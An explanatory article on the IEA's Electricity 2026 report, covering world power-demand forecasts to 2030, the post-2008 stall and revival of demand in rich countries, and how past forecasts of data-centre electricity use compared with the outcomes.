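# The IEA's Electricity 2026 Report: Its Forecast of Power Demand, Data Centres and Grids to 2030

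## The agency, the report and the units it uses

*Electricity 2026* is the latest edition of an annual report on the world's power systems by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. The agency published it on 6 February 2026. The report contains forecasts to 2030 of how much electricity the world will use, which kinds of power plant will generate it and how much carbon dioxide they will emit, along with chapters on grids, prices and blackouts.

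The report's executive summary, the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by an average of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. In the tables of the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), demand rises from 28,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030; one terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Low-emissions sources, here meaning renewables and nuclear power, will generate half of the world's electricity by 2030, up from 42%, according to the IEA's press release, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). Grids are a bottleneck, with more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects stalled in connection queues. Data centres account for about half of the forecast demand growth in the United States, but less than a tenth of the growth worldwide.

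### The International Energy Agency

Seventeen countries, including the United States, Japan, West Germany and the United Kingdom, founded the IEA after the 1973–74 oil crisis so that industrialised countries could respond together to major oil shocks, as the European Commission's *International Energy Agency* recounts. Their main tool was releasing emergency oil stocks onto the market, according to *International Energy Agency (IEA)*, a profile by JODI, an international initiative for sharing energy data. The agency's work later expanded to electricity, renewables and energy statistics in general.

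The entry rules still reflect those origins. According to the IEA's *Membership*, a candidate must belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. It must also have access to oil reserves equal to 90 days of the previous year's net imports, and a programme that could cut national oil consumption by up to 10%. Thirty-two countries have met these terms. In February 2026, ministers invited Colombia to become the 33rd (IEA, 2026). Some press reports treated the invitation as accession, but the agency's website still listed Colombia among six candidates in November, when the IEA published *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026) there. The United States is a member, but its energy secretary, Chris Wright, said in September that it might consider leaving, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms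 on Climate Issues* (2026).

China and India are not IEA members. They are among 14 "association countries", which work with the agency but have no seat on its Governing Board. The IEA expects most of the growth in the world's electricity demand to 2030 to come from countries without a seat, and close to half of it from China alone.

The Governing Board consists of energy ministers or their senior representatives, and its decisions bind member countries under international law, according to the IEA's *Structure*. The board appoints the executive director, currently Fatih Birol, every four years. It also sets the budget, which was €77.9 million in 2024. Governments provide most of the money, partly through voluntary contributions beyond their regular dues. These voluntary contributions covered about a third of spending in 2017. Companies and other private bodies may also contribute, with the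 board's approval. A national audit office from an OECD country checks the accounts.

*Electricity 2026* reflects the views of the agency's staff, the Secretariat. Member governments do not approve its numbers individually and may not share its views, according to a notice at the end of the report. A team led by Eren Çam, an energy analyst at the agency, wrote it, and several dozen outside experts commented on it. These reviewers came from universities, regulators, grid operators and companies such as Hitachi Energy, which makes grid equipment, and Fluence, which sells large batteries. Reviewers from such companies know the technology well, but their employers would gain if governments followed the report's advice to spend more on grids and storage. That interest is relevant to the chapters on those two subjects, though it is not evidence that the forecasts are slanted.

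### The report and its July update

The 2026 edition covers five years, from 2026 to 2030, where earlier editions covered three. It gives special attention to grids and to flexibility, meaning a power system's ability to adjust supply or demand at short notice. The longer horizon makes the report more useful to anyone planning a power line or power plant, which can take years to build, but it also makes the forecast more likely to be wrong.

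Two definitions affect almost every number in the report. The first is that of demand, which the IEA now counts as net demand, leaving out the electricity the power sector uses to run itself. The IEA notes that this is partly why its figures differ from those in previous editions, so some differences between the 2026 tables and older ones don't reflect changes in how much electricity people used.

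The report also defines "advanced economies", where demand is growing again after some 15 years of stagnation. The IEA includes all OECD members plus Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania, so the group contains Mexico and Türkiye but not Singapore or Taiwan. It is based more on memberships than on income, although the United States, the European Union, Japan and Korea account for most of its totals.

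Each July the agency publishes a shorter mid-year update. The 2025 update came out on 30 July (PV Tech, *IEA*, 2025) and the 2026 update on 23 July (Biller, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026). The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) builds on the February report but extends only to the end of 2027, so it has no new figure for 2030.

It also starts from a different base. In February the agency put world demand in 2025 at 28,200 TWh. In July the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) put it at 28,600 TWh and forecast 30,700 TWh for 2027. Both publications have demand growing by 3% in 2025, which suggests that the agency also raised its figures for earlier years. In the July figures, demand grows by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. Subtracting February's 2025 figure from July's 2027 figure would give 2,500 TWh, but the extra 400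 TWh would come from the revision.

### Forecasts and scenarios

*Electricity 2026* is a forecast, so its figures for 2030 are what the agency's analysts expect to happen. The IEA's best-known publication, the *World Energy Outlook* (WEO), instead consists of scenarios, each of which follows from a set of stated assumptions. Press coverage often treats these scenarios as predictions, but the IEA (2025) says, "None of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast."

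*IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, describes the three main scenarios in the November 2026 edition. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have passed into law or brought into force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into effect, without assuming that they will meet every pledge they have made. For the third, Net Zero Emissions by 2050, the analysts start from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100 and work backwards to find what would have to change in today's energy system to reach it.

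Suppose a government has drafted a detailed subsidy for heat pumps and set aside the money, but parliament has yet to vote on it. The Stated Policies Scenario would include the extra electricity those heat pumps use, and the Current Policies Scenario would leave it out. If parliament then rejected the subsidy, neither scenario would be wrong, because each shows only what follows from its own premise. A forecaster has to judge how the vote will go, so the world's actual consumption in 2030 can prove *Electricity 2026* wrong but cannot disprove a scenario.

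The difference is less clear in practice, because forecasts also rest on assumptions. The IEA expects demand in the European Union to grow by around 2% a year "assuming a moderate rebound in industrial activity", which may not happen. The summary tables give a single 2030 figure for each region, with no range or indication of how likely the analysts thought a much higher or lower result was.

### Power, energy and peak load

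Electricity statistics cover both power and energy, which writers often confuse. Power is the rate at which someone generates or uses electricity at a given moment, measured in gigawatts for large systems. Energy is the total generated or used over a period, measured here in terawatt-hours, just as the water in a bath is the total that has flowed from the tap.

Energy is power multiplied by time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, in a year. Consumption of 950 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of what China used in 2025, is therefore equivalent to a constant draw of about 108 GW (950 divided by 8.76). By the same calculation, the whole world's demand in 2025 was an average draw of about 3,200 GW.

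The projects in the connection queues could not supply most of the world's electricity, even though their 2,500 GW is most of that average. A solar farm's capacity in gigawatts is its maximum output, which it reaches for only a few hours on bright days, so 1 GW of solar panels produces far less than 8.76 TWh in a year. The 2,500 GW also includes batteries, which store electricity without generating any, and large loads such as data centres, which consume it.

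In the report's pages on Kenya, the IEA writes that electric motorcycles and other two-wheelers will add 415 GW of demand over five years. It almost certainly meant gigawatt-hours, because the highest demand ever recorded on Kenya's grid is about 2.4 GW. The corrected figure would come to about 1,400 kilowatt-hours a year for each of the 60,000 vehicles that the government expects by 2030.

The report also gives two world totals for electricity. In 2025, power plants generated 32,000 TWh and consumers used 28,200 TWh, a difference of 3,800 TWh, or about 12% of generation. Power stations use some of their output to run their own pumps, fans and other equipment. More is lost as heat in power lines and transformers, and batteries and pumped-hydro plants always give back less than they take in. Growth rates in the report usually refer to demand, while the share of each energy source refers to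 generation. "Half from renewables and nuclear" therefore means about 19,300 TWh of the 37,900 TWh that the IEA expects power plants to generate in 2030.

Peak load is the highest power demand that a system must meet at any moment. A grid has to be able to meet this peak, not just average demand. When Kenya's peak load reached a record in July 2025, the operator did not have to cut anyone off, but some transmission lines were carrying more than 120% of their capacity. The country needs stronger lines, even though the existing ones have spare capacity at other hours. The IEA says that grids built for the peak often have substantial unused capacity the rest of the time.

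Two customers with the same annual consumption can therefore need very different amounts of grid capacity. A data centre that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 8.76 TWh a year and adds 1 GW to the peak. A city's air conditioners might use the same 8.76 TWh entirely within the 1,000 hottest hours of the year. They would draw 8.76 GW on average during those hours, and the grid would need nearly nine times as much capacity.

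### What a data centre contains

A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere, and the equipment that powers and cools them. The servers stand in racks, alongside data storage and network equipment. Nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat, so chillers, fans or liquid cooling must run whenever the servers do. Transformers lower the supply voltage to a level the servers can use. If the grid fails, batteries take over within a fraction of a second, usually until diesel generators start.

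Engineers measure a data centre's overhead by power usage effectiveness, the site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. At a value of 1.3, every 100 units of electricity used for computing needs another 30 for cooling and losses. AI-focused data centres mainly house AI chips, such as graphics processing units, which perform many calculations in parallel. Racks of these chips draw much more power than racks of ordinary servers, and a single site can become a large load, a customer whose demand is big enough to affect planning of the surrounding grid.

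Some data centres are very small. KenGen, a Kenyan power company, has a modular data centre of 52 kilowatts. In July 2025 it installed a 1.16 megawatt-hour battery there, enough to run the site at full load for about 22 hours. A data centre drawing 1 GW would empty that battery in roughly four seconds. Because sizes vary so much, the number of data centres is a poor guide to their electricity use, and the useful figures are the power they draw and the energy they consume.

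The IEA counts data centres in the buildings sector, with homes, shops and offices, rather than in industry. A forecast of strong growth in "buildings" therefore includes servers as well as air conditioners and heat pumps. National statistics may classify data centres differently. For China, the agency cites a 17% rise in demand in 2025 for a category that combines data centres with 5G networks and other digital services, so the figure does not show how much of the rise came from data centres alone.

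## Why electricity demand in rich countries stalled after 2008 and is rising again

Electricity use in rich countries rose for most of the twentieth century and then levelled off around the 2008 financial crisis. *Evidence of a Decline in Electricity Use by U.S. Households* (Davis, 2017) reports that American homes used ten times as much electricity per person in 2010 as in 1950, an increase of about 4% a year. Consumption then fell noticeably in 2012 and stayed flat, even though the economy was recovering.

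Figures for the whole US economy show the same break. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, reports in *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) that US electricity demand grew by 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, or about 1.4% over the fourteen years. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the demand chapter of the IEA's *Electricity 2026*, describes a 15-year stagnation across the advanced economies as a group.

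Electricity use still changed within countries while national totals stayed flat. In the United States, it was generally falling slightly in the Northeast and growing somewhat in the South, according to *US electricity use no longer growing* (2016) by the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a research group that promotes energy efficiency.

### What held demand down

The IEA, the EIA and ACEEE all name efficiency as a cause of the stall. A 9-watt LED bulb gives about as much light as an old 60-watt one, so a household that replaces ten old bulbs, each used for three hours a day, saves about 560 kilowatt-hours a year. ACEEE credits product standards, building codes and utilities' efficiency programmes. It also campaigns for these measures, but the EIA gives efficiency a large role too.

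Davis found that the decline in household electricity use occurred in virtually every state and in all seasons. A new product sold nationwide could produce that pattern, but a run of mild winters or a regional recession would not. Davis argues that LEDs and other efficient lighting were particularly important, but describes the search for causes as preliminary. The Kansas City Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, also points to LEDs, along with modern heating and cooling systems.

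The second cause is a change in what rich countries produce. The IEA calls it "industrial restructuring", and the EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025) describes a shift from manufacturing to services, which tend to use less energy. Some heavy industry moved abroad, some plants closed without a foreign replacement, and services grew faster than manufacturing. Neither agency gives separate figures for these changes. Rich countries plausibly moved some of their electricity demand to China and elsewhere along with their factories, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

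Slower economic growth also mattered, though it cannot explain the stall by itself, because the US economy grew during most of the flat years. The Kansas City Fed shows that the amount of electricity the country uses per dollar of output has been falling since the early 1990s. If that amount falls by 2% a year, electricity demand rises by about 1% when the economy grows by 3%, but stays flat when the economy grows by 2%. A modest slowdown after 2008 could therefore have stopped demand from growing even if efficiency improved no faster than before.

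There was also little new demand to offset the savings. Most cars still ran on petrol, and many buildings burned gas or oil for heat. Electricity's share of the energy consumers use stayed just above 20% in the United States, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand, according to the IEA. In 2019, *The mysterious case of disappearing electricity demand*, by IEA analysts Bouckaert and Goodson, still described only moderate growth ahead in advanced economies, with electricity's share rising from 22% to 27% by 2040.

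### Consumption per person

Consumption per person fell because populations kept growing while total demand did not. It peaked at 13,700 kilowatt-hours in the United States in 2005 and at 6,410 in the European Union in 2008, according to the IEA. The agency expects the United States to pass its peak by 2030 and the EU to pass its own, but gives no year for the EU.

These records are hard to reconcile with the report's own demand tables. In the tables, demand in 2030 is 4,657 TWh in the United States and 2,787 TWh in the EU. At those levels, consumption per person would exceed its old peak only if the United States had fewer than about 340 million people and the EU fewer than 435 million, and both already have more. The per-person series probably uses a broader definition of consumption than the net demand in the tables, so readers cannot use the tables to check when the records will be broken.

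### The turn in demand

US demand began to rise again after 2020. The EIA puts growth between 2020 and 2025 at about 1.7% a year, or almost 9% in total, compared with a total of 1.4% over the fourteen years to 2019. Measuring from 2020 somewhat overstates the increase, because the pandemic had depressed consumption that year.

The Kansas City Fed calculated that commercial customers, which include data centres, accounted for 60% of the growth in US electricity demand between 2021 and 2023. Most of the increase in commercial demand was in Virginia, North Dakota and Texas, while demand from these customers was fairly stable in the rest of the country. A general economic recovery would have raised consumption more evenly. Virginia and Texas have the most data centres, and North Dakota has few, but its cheap energy has attracted large computing facilities. California also has many data centres,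 but its demand fell.

Electricity demand began rising again later in Europe than in the United States, and it has grown more slowly. EU demand fell in 2022 and 2023, then grew by 1.6% in 2024 and 0.9% in 2025. US demand grew by 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025.

### How much of the growth was weather

Weather raised all four of those growth rates to some degree. A cold winter increases demand that year, but if the next winter is normal, the extra heating demand disappears and growth is lower than it would otherwise have been. Forecasters who treat the increase as a trend will overestimate future demand.

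In 2024 a hot American summer increased the use of air conditioning. In 2025 the main weather effect was a cold winter, with about 10% more heating degree days than the year before. Heating degree days measure how far a day's average temperature falls below the level at which buildings need heating, which US statistics set at 65°F, or about 18°C. A day that averages 8°C counts as 10 heating degree days. The yearly total is a rough index of how much heating people need, so a 10% increase means buildings need roughly 10% more heat.

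Its electricity demand rises by much less than 10%, partly because heating is only one use of electricity and partly because many homes burn fuel for heat. Around half of US households heat mainly with natural gas or propane, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

The IEA reports that buildings accounted for over 70% of US demand growth in both 2024 and 2025. This category includes heaters and air conditioners as well as data centres, so the figure does not separate weather from lasting causes. A later IEA review, *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, attributes 80% of US growth in 2025 to buildings, and around half to data centres alone. That leaves about 30%, or some 27 TWh, for all other buildings, including the extra heating. Even if the cold caused all of this remaining growth, US demand would still have grown by about 1.5% without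 it. Growth without the effects of weather may have been higher, since air conditioning use probably fell somewhat in 2025 after the hot summer of 2024.

The IEA estimated that electricity demand in the European Union would have grown by about 0.6% in 2025, instead of 0.9%, if the weather had been the same as in 2024. Weather therefore accounted for roughly a third of the increase. The first months of the year were cold, and summer heatwaves raised the use of air conditioning in countries such as Spain and France.

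Electric cars and heat pumps are more lasting sources of demand because their owners will keep using them for years. Battery-powered cars made up just over 17% of new EU registrations in 2025, up from less than 14% in 2024. Heat pump sales rose by an average of 9% in 13 European countries in the first half of 2025, although they remained below their 2022 record.

### The US forecast to 2030

The IEA expects US electricity demand to rise by 426 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or 1.9% a year. It attributes about half of the increase to data centres and most of the rest to air conditioning, heat pumps, electric vehicles and industry, including new semiconductor and battery factories.

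This is more than twice the average growth rate of the past decade, but demand would not have to grow faster than it has recently. US demand grew by 113 TWh in 2024 and 89 TWh in 2025, and the forecast implies average growth of 85 TWh a year. The growth may be very uneven across the country. In February 2026, the EIA forecast that demand would grow by an average of 10% a year between 2025 and 2027 on the grid that covers most of Texas, and by 3% on the PJM grid, which serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

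### The EU forecast and its industrial assumption

The IEA expects EU demand to rise by 295 TWh by 2030. That is an average of 59 TWh a year, more than double the 2025 increase of 23 TWh and well above the 39 TWh added in 2024. Even with that growth, the agency does not expect EU consumption to return to its 2021 level before 2028.

The report gives the growth rate of EU electricity demand as "around 2%" a year in the executive summary and as 2.3% in the demand chapter and tables. Both are roundings of the same forecast, which works out to 2.26% from the demand figures. The rounding matters in calculations, because growth of exactly 2% a year would add about 259 TWh by 2030, 36 TWh less than the tables show.

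The low starting point results from the energy crisis. After Russia cut gas deliveries, gas and electricity became so expensive that many energy-intensive plants, such as chemical works and metal smelters, reduced production. Industrial electricity use fell by about 6% in 2022 and again in 2023. The trade publication Power Technology reported that in July 2023 the IEA expected the two-year fall in total EU demand to be the largest on record, returning consumption to levels last seen in 2002.

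Industry has recovered little since then. Its electricity use rose by close to 2% in 2024 and was broadly flat in 2025, leaving it about 10% below 2021. The IEA nevertheless assumes a moderate recovery that adds around 50 TWh by 2030. This may not happen, because high prices may have closed some plants permanently, and lower prices would not restore their demand.

Other indicators do not yet show a strong recovery. The euro area's manufacturing Purchasing Managers' Index, a monthly survey in which a reading above 50 means expansion, was below 50 for more than 40 months, except in August 2025, when it was 50.7. EU factories made around 10% fewer motor vehicles in 2025 than in 2019. The chemical industry was operating 9.5% below its 2014–2019 level, according to its trade association, CEFIC. Pharmaceutical companies did well. In February 2025, the European Commission launched its Clean Industrial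 Deal, with plans to mobilise over €100 billion for clean manufacturing. The forecast for Germany depends particularly on an industrial revival. Electricity demand there grew by around 0.5% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow by over 2.5% a year to 2030, partly because it assumes that energy-intensive industries will gradually recover.

If industry adds nothing and the rest of the forecast holds, EU demand will still grow by about 1.9% a year. Industry therefore accounts for about a sixth of the expected increase. Buildings contribute the most, mainly through cooling, heat pumps and commercial activity, with a sizeable share from data centres.

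The IEA expects transport to add more than 100 TWh, which may be the more doubtful part of its forecast. An electric car uses roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so 100 TWh would supply about 40 million of them. Europeans buy around 11 million new cars a year, or about 55 million over five years, so nearly three quarters of those would have to be electric. That share looks too high, so vans, lorries, buses and trains would have to account for much of the increase.

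### Canada, Japan, Korea and Australia

The IEA also expects electricity demand in several other rich countries to grow faster than it did over the past decade, although it forecasts slower growth in Canada and Japan than in 2025.

| | Demand growth in 2025 | Forecast average yearly growth, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| European Union | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Canada | just over 3% | 1.3% |
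| Japan | about 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Korea | roughly flat | 1.3% |
| Australia | just over 1% | 1.2% |

Canada's electricity demand had been effectively flat for a decade, and grew 0.4% in 2024, before jumping in 2025. There were almost 10% more heating degree days in 2025, so colder weather caused at least part of the jump. The IEA expects data centres, electric heating and electric transport to keep demand growing, but more slowly than in 2025.

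Japan's electricity demand had been declining for a decade, but new uses now outweigh the efficiency gains that held it down after 2008. The IEA expects households to keep using less, by 0.6% a year, as their equipment becomes more efficient. It expects commercial and industrial demand to more than make up for this, growing by 1.8% a year as companies open data centres and semiconductor factories.

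Korea's forecast also depends on chip factories, data centres and electrification. Consumption was roughly flat in 2025, but heatwaves pushed peak load to a record 104 GW in August.

### The rich countries' share of world growth

Advanced economies accounted for 17% of the growth in world electricity demand in 2024 and almost 20% in 2025. The IEA expects their share to stay close to 20% through 2030.

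Rich countries added less electricity demand in 2025 than in 2024, even though their share of global growth rose from 17% to almost 20%. World demand grew by about 1,150 TWh in 2024, of which rich countries added roughly 196 TWh. In 2025 it grew by only about 810 TWh, of which they added roughly 160 TWh. Their share rose because growth slowed even more elsewhere. An early monsoon in India and milder weather in Southeast Asia reduced the need for air conditioning.

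In the previous decade the share was around 5%, or some 35 TWh a year, so even the lower figure for 2025 is more than four times as high. Demand in advanced economies grew by 1.6% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), but that was still only about half the world rate.

If rich countries account for 20% of the growth in demand forecast to 2030, they would add about 1,080 TWh, or 216 TWh a year. The United States and the EU together account for two thirds of that. The US forecast does not require growth to speed up, so much of the extra growth the IEA expects from rich countries has to come from Europe.

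### Demand in 2026

US electricity demand in 2026, the first year of the forecast period, has grown roughly as the IEA expected. In July, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecast growth of close to 2% for the year. The EIA raised its own forecast from 1.9% in February to 2.2% in October, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). In the October forecast, commercial demand grows by 3.7%, up from 2.9% in 2025, and industrial demand by 1.2%, up from 0.7%.

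Weather again makes the underlying trend harder to see. The EIA attributes much of 2026's rise in wholesale electricity prices to extreme weather, including winter storm Fern and an unusually warm summer. Both probably raised consumption too. The EIA's forecast for demand growth in 2027 was 2.5% in February and 1.6% in October, although the two figures use slightly different measures of demand.

Small differences between forecasts and results also mean little while the statistics are still being revised. In July 2025, the IEA's *Global electricity demand on course to expand robustly in 2025 and 2026* (2025) put growth in US electricity demand in 2024 at 2.1%. By February 2026, the agency had raised that figure to 2.8%, perhaps partly because it had changed its definition of demand.

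In July, the IEA forecast that electricity demand in the European Union would grow by 2% in 2026, about twice the rate of 2025. Demand would then need to grow by about 2.3% a year from 2027 to reach the forecast for 2030. But the agency attributed the faster growth partly to a cold first quarter and to cooling during heatwaves, so the underlying increase was probably smaller. Average wholesale electricity prices in the EU were also more than 30% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, after a disruption to gas supplies. Those higher prices make it less likely that energy-intensive industry will recover as the February forecast assumed.

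## How earlier forecasts of data-centre electricity use fared

The IEA's forecast for the United States depends heavily on data centres, and forecasters have misjudged the industry's electricity use before. In 1999 two American writers predicted far too much growth, and in the 2010s some careful researchers predicted too little.

### The 1999 claim that computing would take half the grid

On 31 May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by its columnist Peter Huber and the analyst Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity. The share rose to about 13% when they included the power needed to build and run computers that were not online. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power "within the next decade".

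*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the long argument it started. Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, could not reconstruct most of the article's numbers. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC with its accessories drew 1,000 watts and was online for 12 hours a week, which they said came to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, but those inputs give only 624 kilowatt-hours. Four specialists from a national laboratory, the US Environmental Protection Agency and an electronics trade association wrote to *Forbes* that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts.

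Lovins also pointed out that Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, which had published the underlying report and had ties to the coal industry. Mills replied that a government survey had found that computers in commercial buildings already used 4% of the national electricity supply in 1995, close to the 6% his own model gave for all computers that year.

The most detailed rebuttal came in December from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre in California. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) went through Mills's estimate item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* and cut it by 88%.

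| Electricity use linked to the internet, US, about 1998 | Mills (TWh) | Koomey and colleagues (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 |
| Manufacturing the equipment | 29 | 6.0 |
| Total | 295 | 36 |

The largest correction concerned mainframes, the large central computers of the time. Mills assumed that 33,000 of them used 250 kilowatts each, half of it for cooling. The other 125 kilowatts was close to the draw of the laboratory's own supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world. A then-current IBM mainframe was rated at a maximum of 6.4 kilowatts, and electronic equipment usually draws a third to a half of its rating. Koomey and colleagues therefore started from 3.2 kilowatts, quadrupled it to allow for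 accessories and added half again for cooling, for a total of 19.2 kilowatts. For the smaller web servers, Mills had assumed that each website had its own, although one server can host dozens of sites.

The memo did not address Mills's growth forecast and called its figures preliminary. Its lower starting point still made his forecast much harder to believe. If the internet used 36 TWh, about 1% of US electricity, its share would have had to grow fifty-fold to reach half, compared with about sixfold from Mills's 8%.

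Later estimates were much closer to the laboratory's. Berkeley Lab (2001) put the consumption of all US office equipment, online or not, at 71 TWh in 1999. With telecoms and network equipment included, the share was about 3% of US electricity, according to the laboratory's project page *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, compared with Mills's 13%. The press nevertheless kept citing Mills's numbers for more than a year. By 2010, when half the grid was forecast to be powering the digital economy, data centres used about 2% of US electricity, according to slides by NASEO, an association of state energy officials. That figure leaves out PCs and networks, but they could not have raised the total to half.

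Huber and Mills were right that computing would need more power. US data centres almost doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025).

### Why consumption barely grew in the 2010s

Growth in electricity use then slowed, even though people used the internet far more. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that computing in the world's data centres rose by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by about 6%. They measured computing by the number of "compute instances", roughly the number of applications running on the world's servers (AGCI, *March 2020 Research Review*, 2020).

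A rise of 550% means 6.5 times as much computing, so each unit of computing used about 84% less electricity in 2018 than in 2010. Anyone who assumed in 2010 that electricity use would grow in proportion to computing would have predicted about six times the actual consumption for 2018.

Much of the saving came from moving work out of small server rooms. Businesses' own data centres held 85% of the world's data-centre capacity in 2005 and hold around 28% now, according to the IEA. Most of the rest is in shared buildings that rent out space or servers, and in "hyperscale" sites, the very large facilities run by companies such as Google and Amazon. These companies cool their servers more efficiently and keep them busier. Keeping servers busy saves electricity because an idle server still draws a lot of power, around 60% of its maximum in 2010 and around 35% for a modern one.

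Suppose an old server in a company basement runs at 15% of capacity. It draws 60% of its maximum power to stay on, plus 15% of the remaining 40%, or 66% in total. If the building uses as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as for computing, the total is 132% of the server's maximum. A modern server with the same maximum power, running at 50% of capacity in a hyperscale site with 15% overhead, uses about 78% of that maximum, including the overhead. It does more than three times the work on about 40% less electricity, before counting any improvement in the chips.

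Companies could make most of these savings only once. Hyperscale sites had already cut their overheads to about 14% of the electricity used for computing by 2024, which limits further savings. Few businesses still have large server rooms to close. AI servers are already heavily used, so keeping them busier would save less. Chipmakers are also approaching the limits of how small they can make transistors.

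The IEA estimates that data centres' electricity use grew by 3% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 10% a year from 2015 to 2024, accelerating sharply from around 2017. It names cloud computing, online video, social media and AI as causes. Servers with graphics processing units or similar chips, which the IEA calls accelerated servers, use less electricity for a given task than ordinary servers, but they also made many new tasks possible, and companies bought them in large numbers.

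The research by Masanet and colleagues therefore described a period that was already ending when they published it. They did warn industry and governments against complacency, according to the Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*. In *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever*, Hölzle (2020), who ran Google's technical infrastructure, welcomed the findings on the company's behalf as proof that the industry's efforts had worked.

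In 2016, Shehabi and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory projected in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, little more than in 2014. The IEA later estimated that they used 108 TWh in 2020, almost 50% more than projected.

### The IEA's January 2024 range

In the 2024 edition of its electricity report, the IEA estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies had together used 460 TWh in 2022, and expected them to use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, according to a passage reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). Its base case was just over 800 TWh. Many readers remember the forecast as 1,000 TWh, which was close to the top of the range. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics correctly called that figure a worst case in *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026*.

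The range is very wide for a forecast only two years ahead. It spans 430 TWh, nearly as much as the agency's estimate of these uses' total consumption in 2022.

The IEA soon revised its estimate of past use as well. In January 2024 it had put data centres at about 2% of world electricity demand in 2022. In July it lowered this to 1–1.3%, as reported in Current's *Global electricity demand growth in 2024 to be highest in five years*, and forecast 1.5–3% for 2026.

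### The laboratory's US range of December 2024

In December 2024 the Berkeley laboratory published a new US estimate. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Shehabi and colleagues, put data-centre consumption at 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity, and projected that it would reach 325–580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7–12%. The range was wide largely because it was uncertain how many AI servers companies would buy and how intensively they would run them.

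Even the top of this range, which implies that consumption would more than triple in five years, is far below the half that Huber and Mills predicted. The range also covers only one country, where data centres make up an unusually large share of demand.

### The April 2025 re-estimate

The IEA published *Energy and AI*, its first full report on the subject, in April 2025. It estimated that the world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity, and projected that they would use 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% (IEA, *Energy demand from AI*). The IEA's April 2026 projection for 2030 was almost the same, at about 950 TWh.

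The 2025 report's figure for data-centre electricity use in 2024 is lower than the January 2024 report's figure for 2022, mostly because the newer report excludes cryptocurrency mining. The agency had estimated that mining used about 110 TWh in 2022, which leaves around 350 TWh of the earlier total for data centres. The 2025 report's tables give 269 TWh for 2020 and 361 TWh for 2023, which implies roughly 330 TWh for 2022, only slightly less than the earlier figure excluding mining.

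The outlook for 2026 fell by more. Excluding roughly 160 TWh for cryptocurrencies, the old base case had data centres using a little over 640 TWh that year. If their use grew steadily from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, it would be about 550 TWh in 2026, around 15% lower than in the old base case.

The agency's later figures for the US were also lower. According to S&P Global (2024), the agency estimated in January 2024 that US data centres used 200 TWh in 2022 and forecast that they would use almost 260 TWh in 2026. The 2025 tables show 154 TWh for 2023, and cryptocurrency may again explain part of the difference.

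The IEA also changed its method. In 2024 it had relied heavily on others' published estimates for data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies. For the 2025 report it built its own model, adapted from one that the Berkeley laboratory had developed over two decades. The model's main input was market researchers' forecasts of server shipments.

The analysts ran the model under four sets of assumptions:

| Case | Main assumption | World use in 2030 (TWh) | World use in 2035 (TWh) |
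|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI and fewer limits on building | 1,264 | 1,719 |
| Base | Server shipments follow industry projections | 946 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for computing, with better software, chips and cooling | 792 | 972 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption of AI, less investment and local bottlenecks | 669 | 707 |

Consumption grows by about 60% between 2024 and 2030 even in the Headwinds case, and roughly triples in the Lift-Off case. In the High Efficiency case, people use AI just as much as in the Base case, but consumption is lower because each task takes less power. Headwinds is also below the Base case, because companies struggle to make money from AI and cut their investment. Consumption in Headwinds levels off after 2030, as efficiency gains cancel out most of the remaining growth in use.

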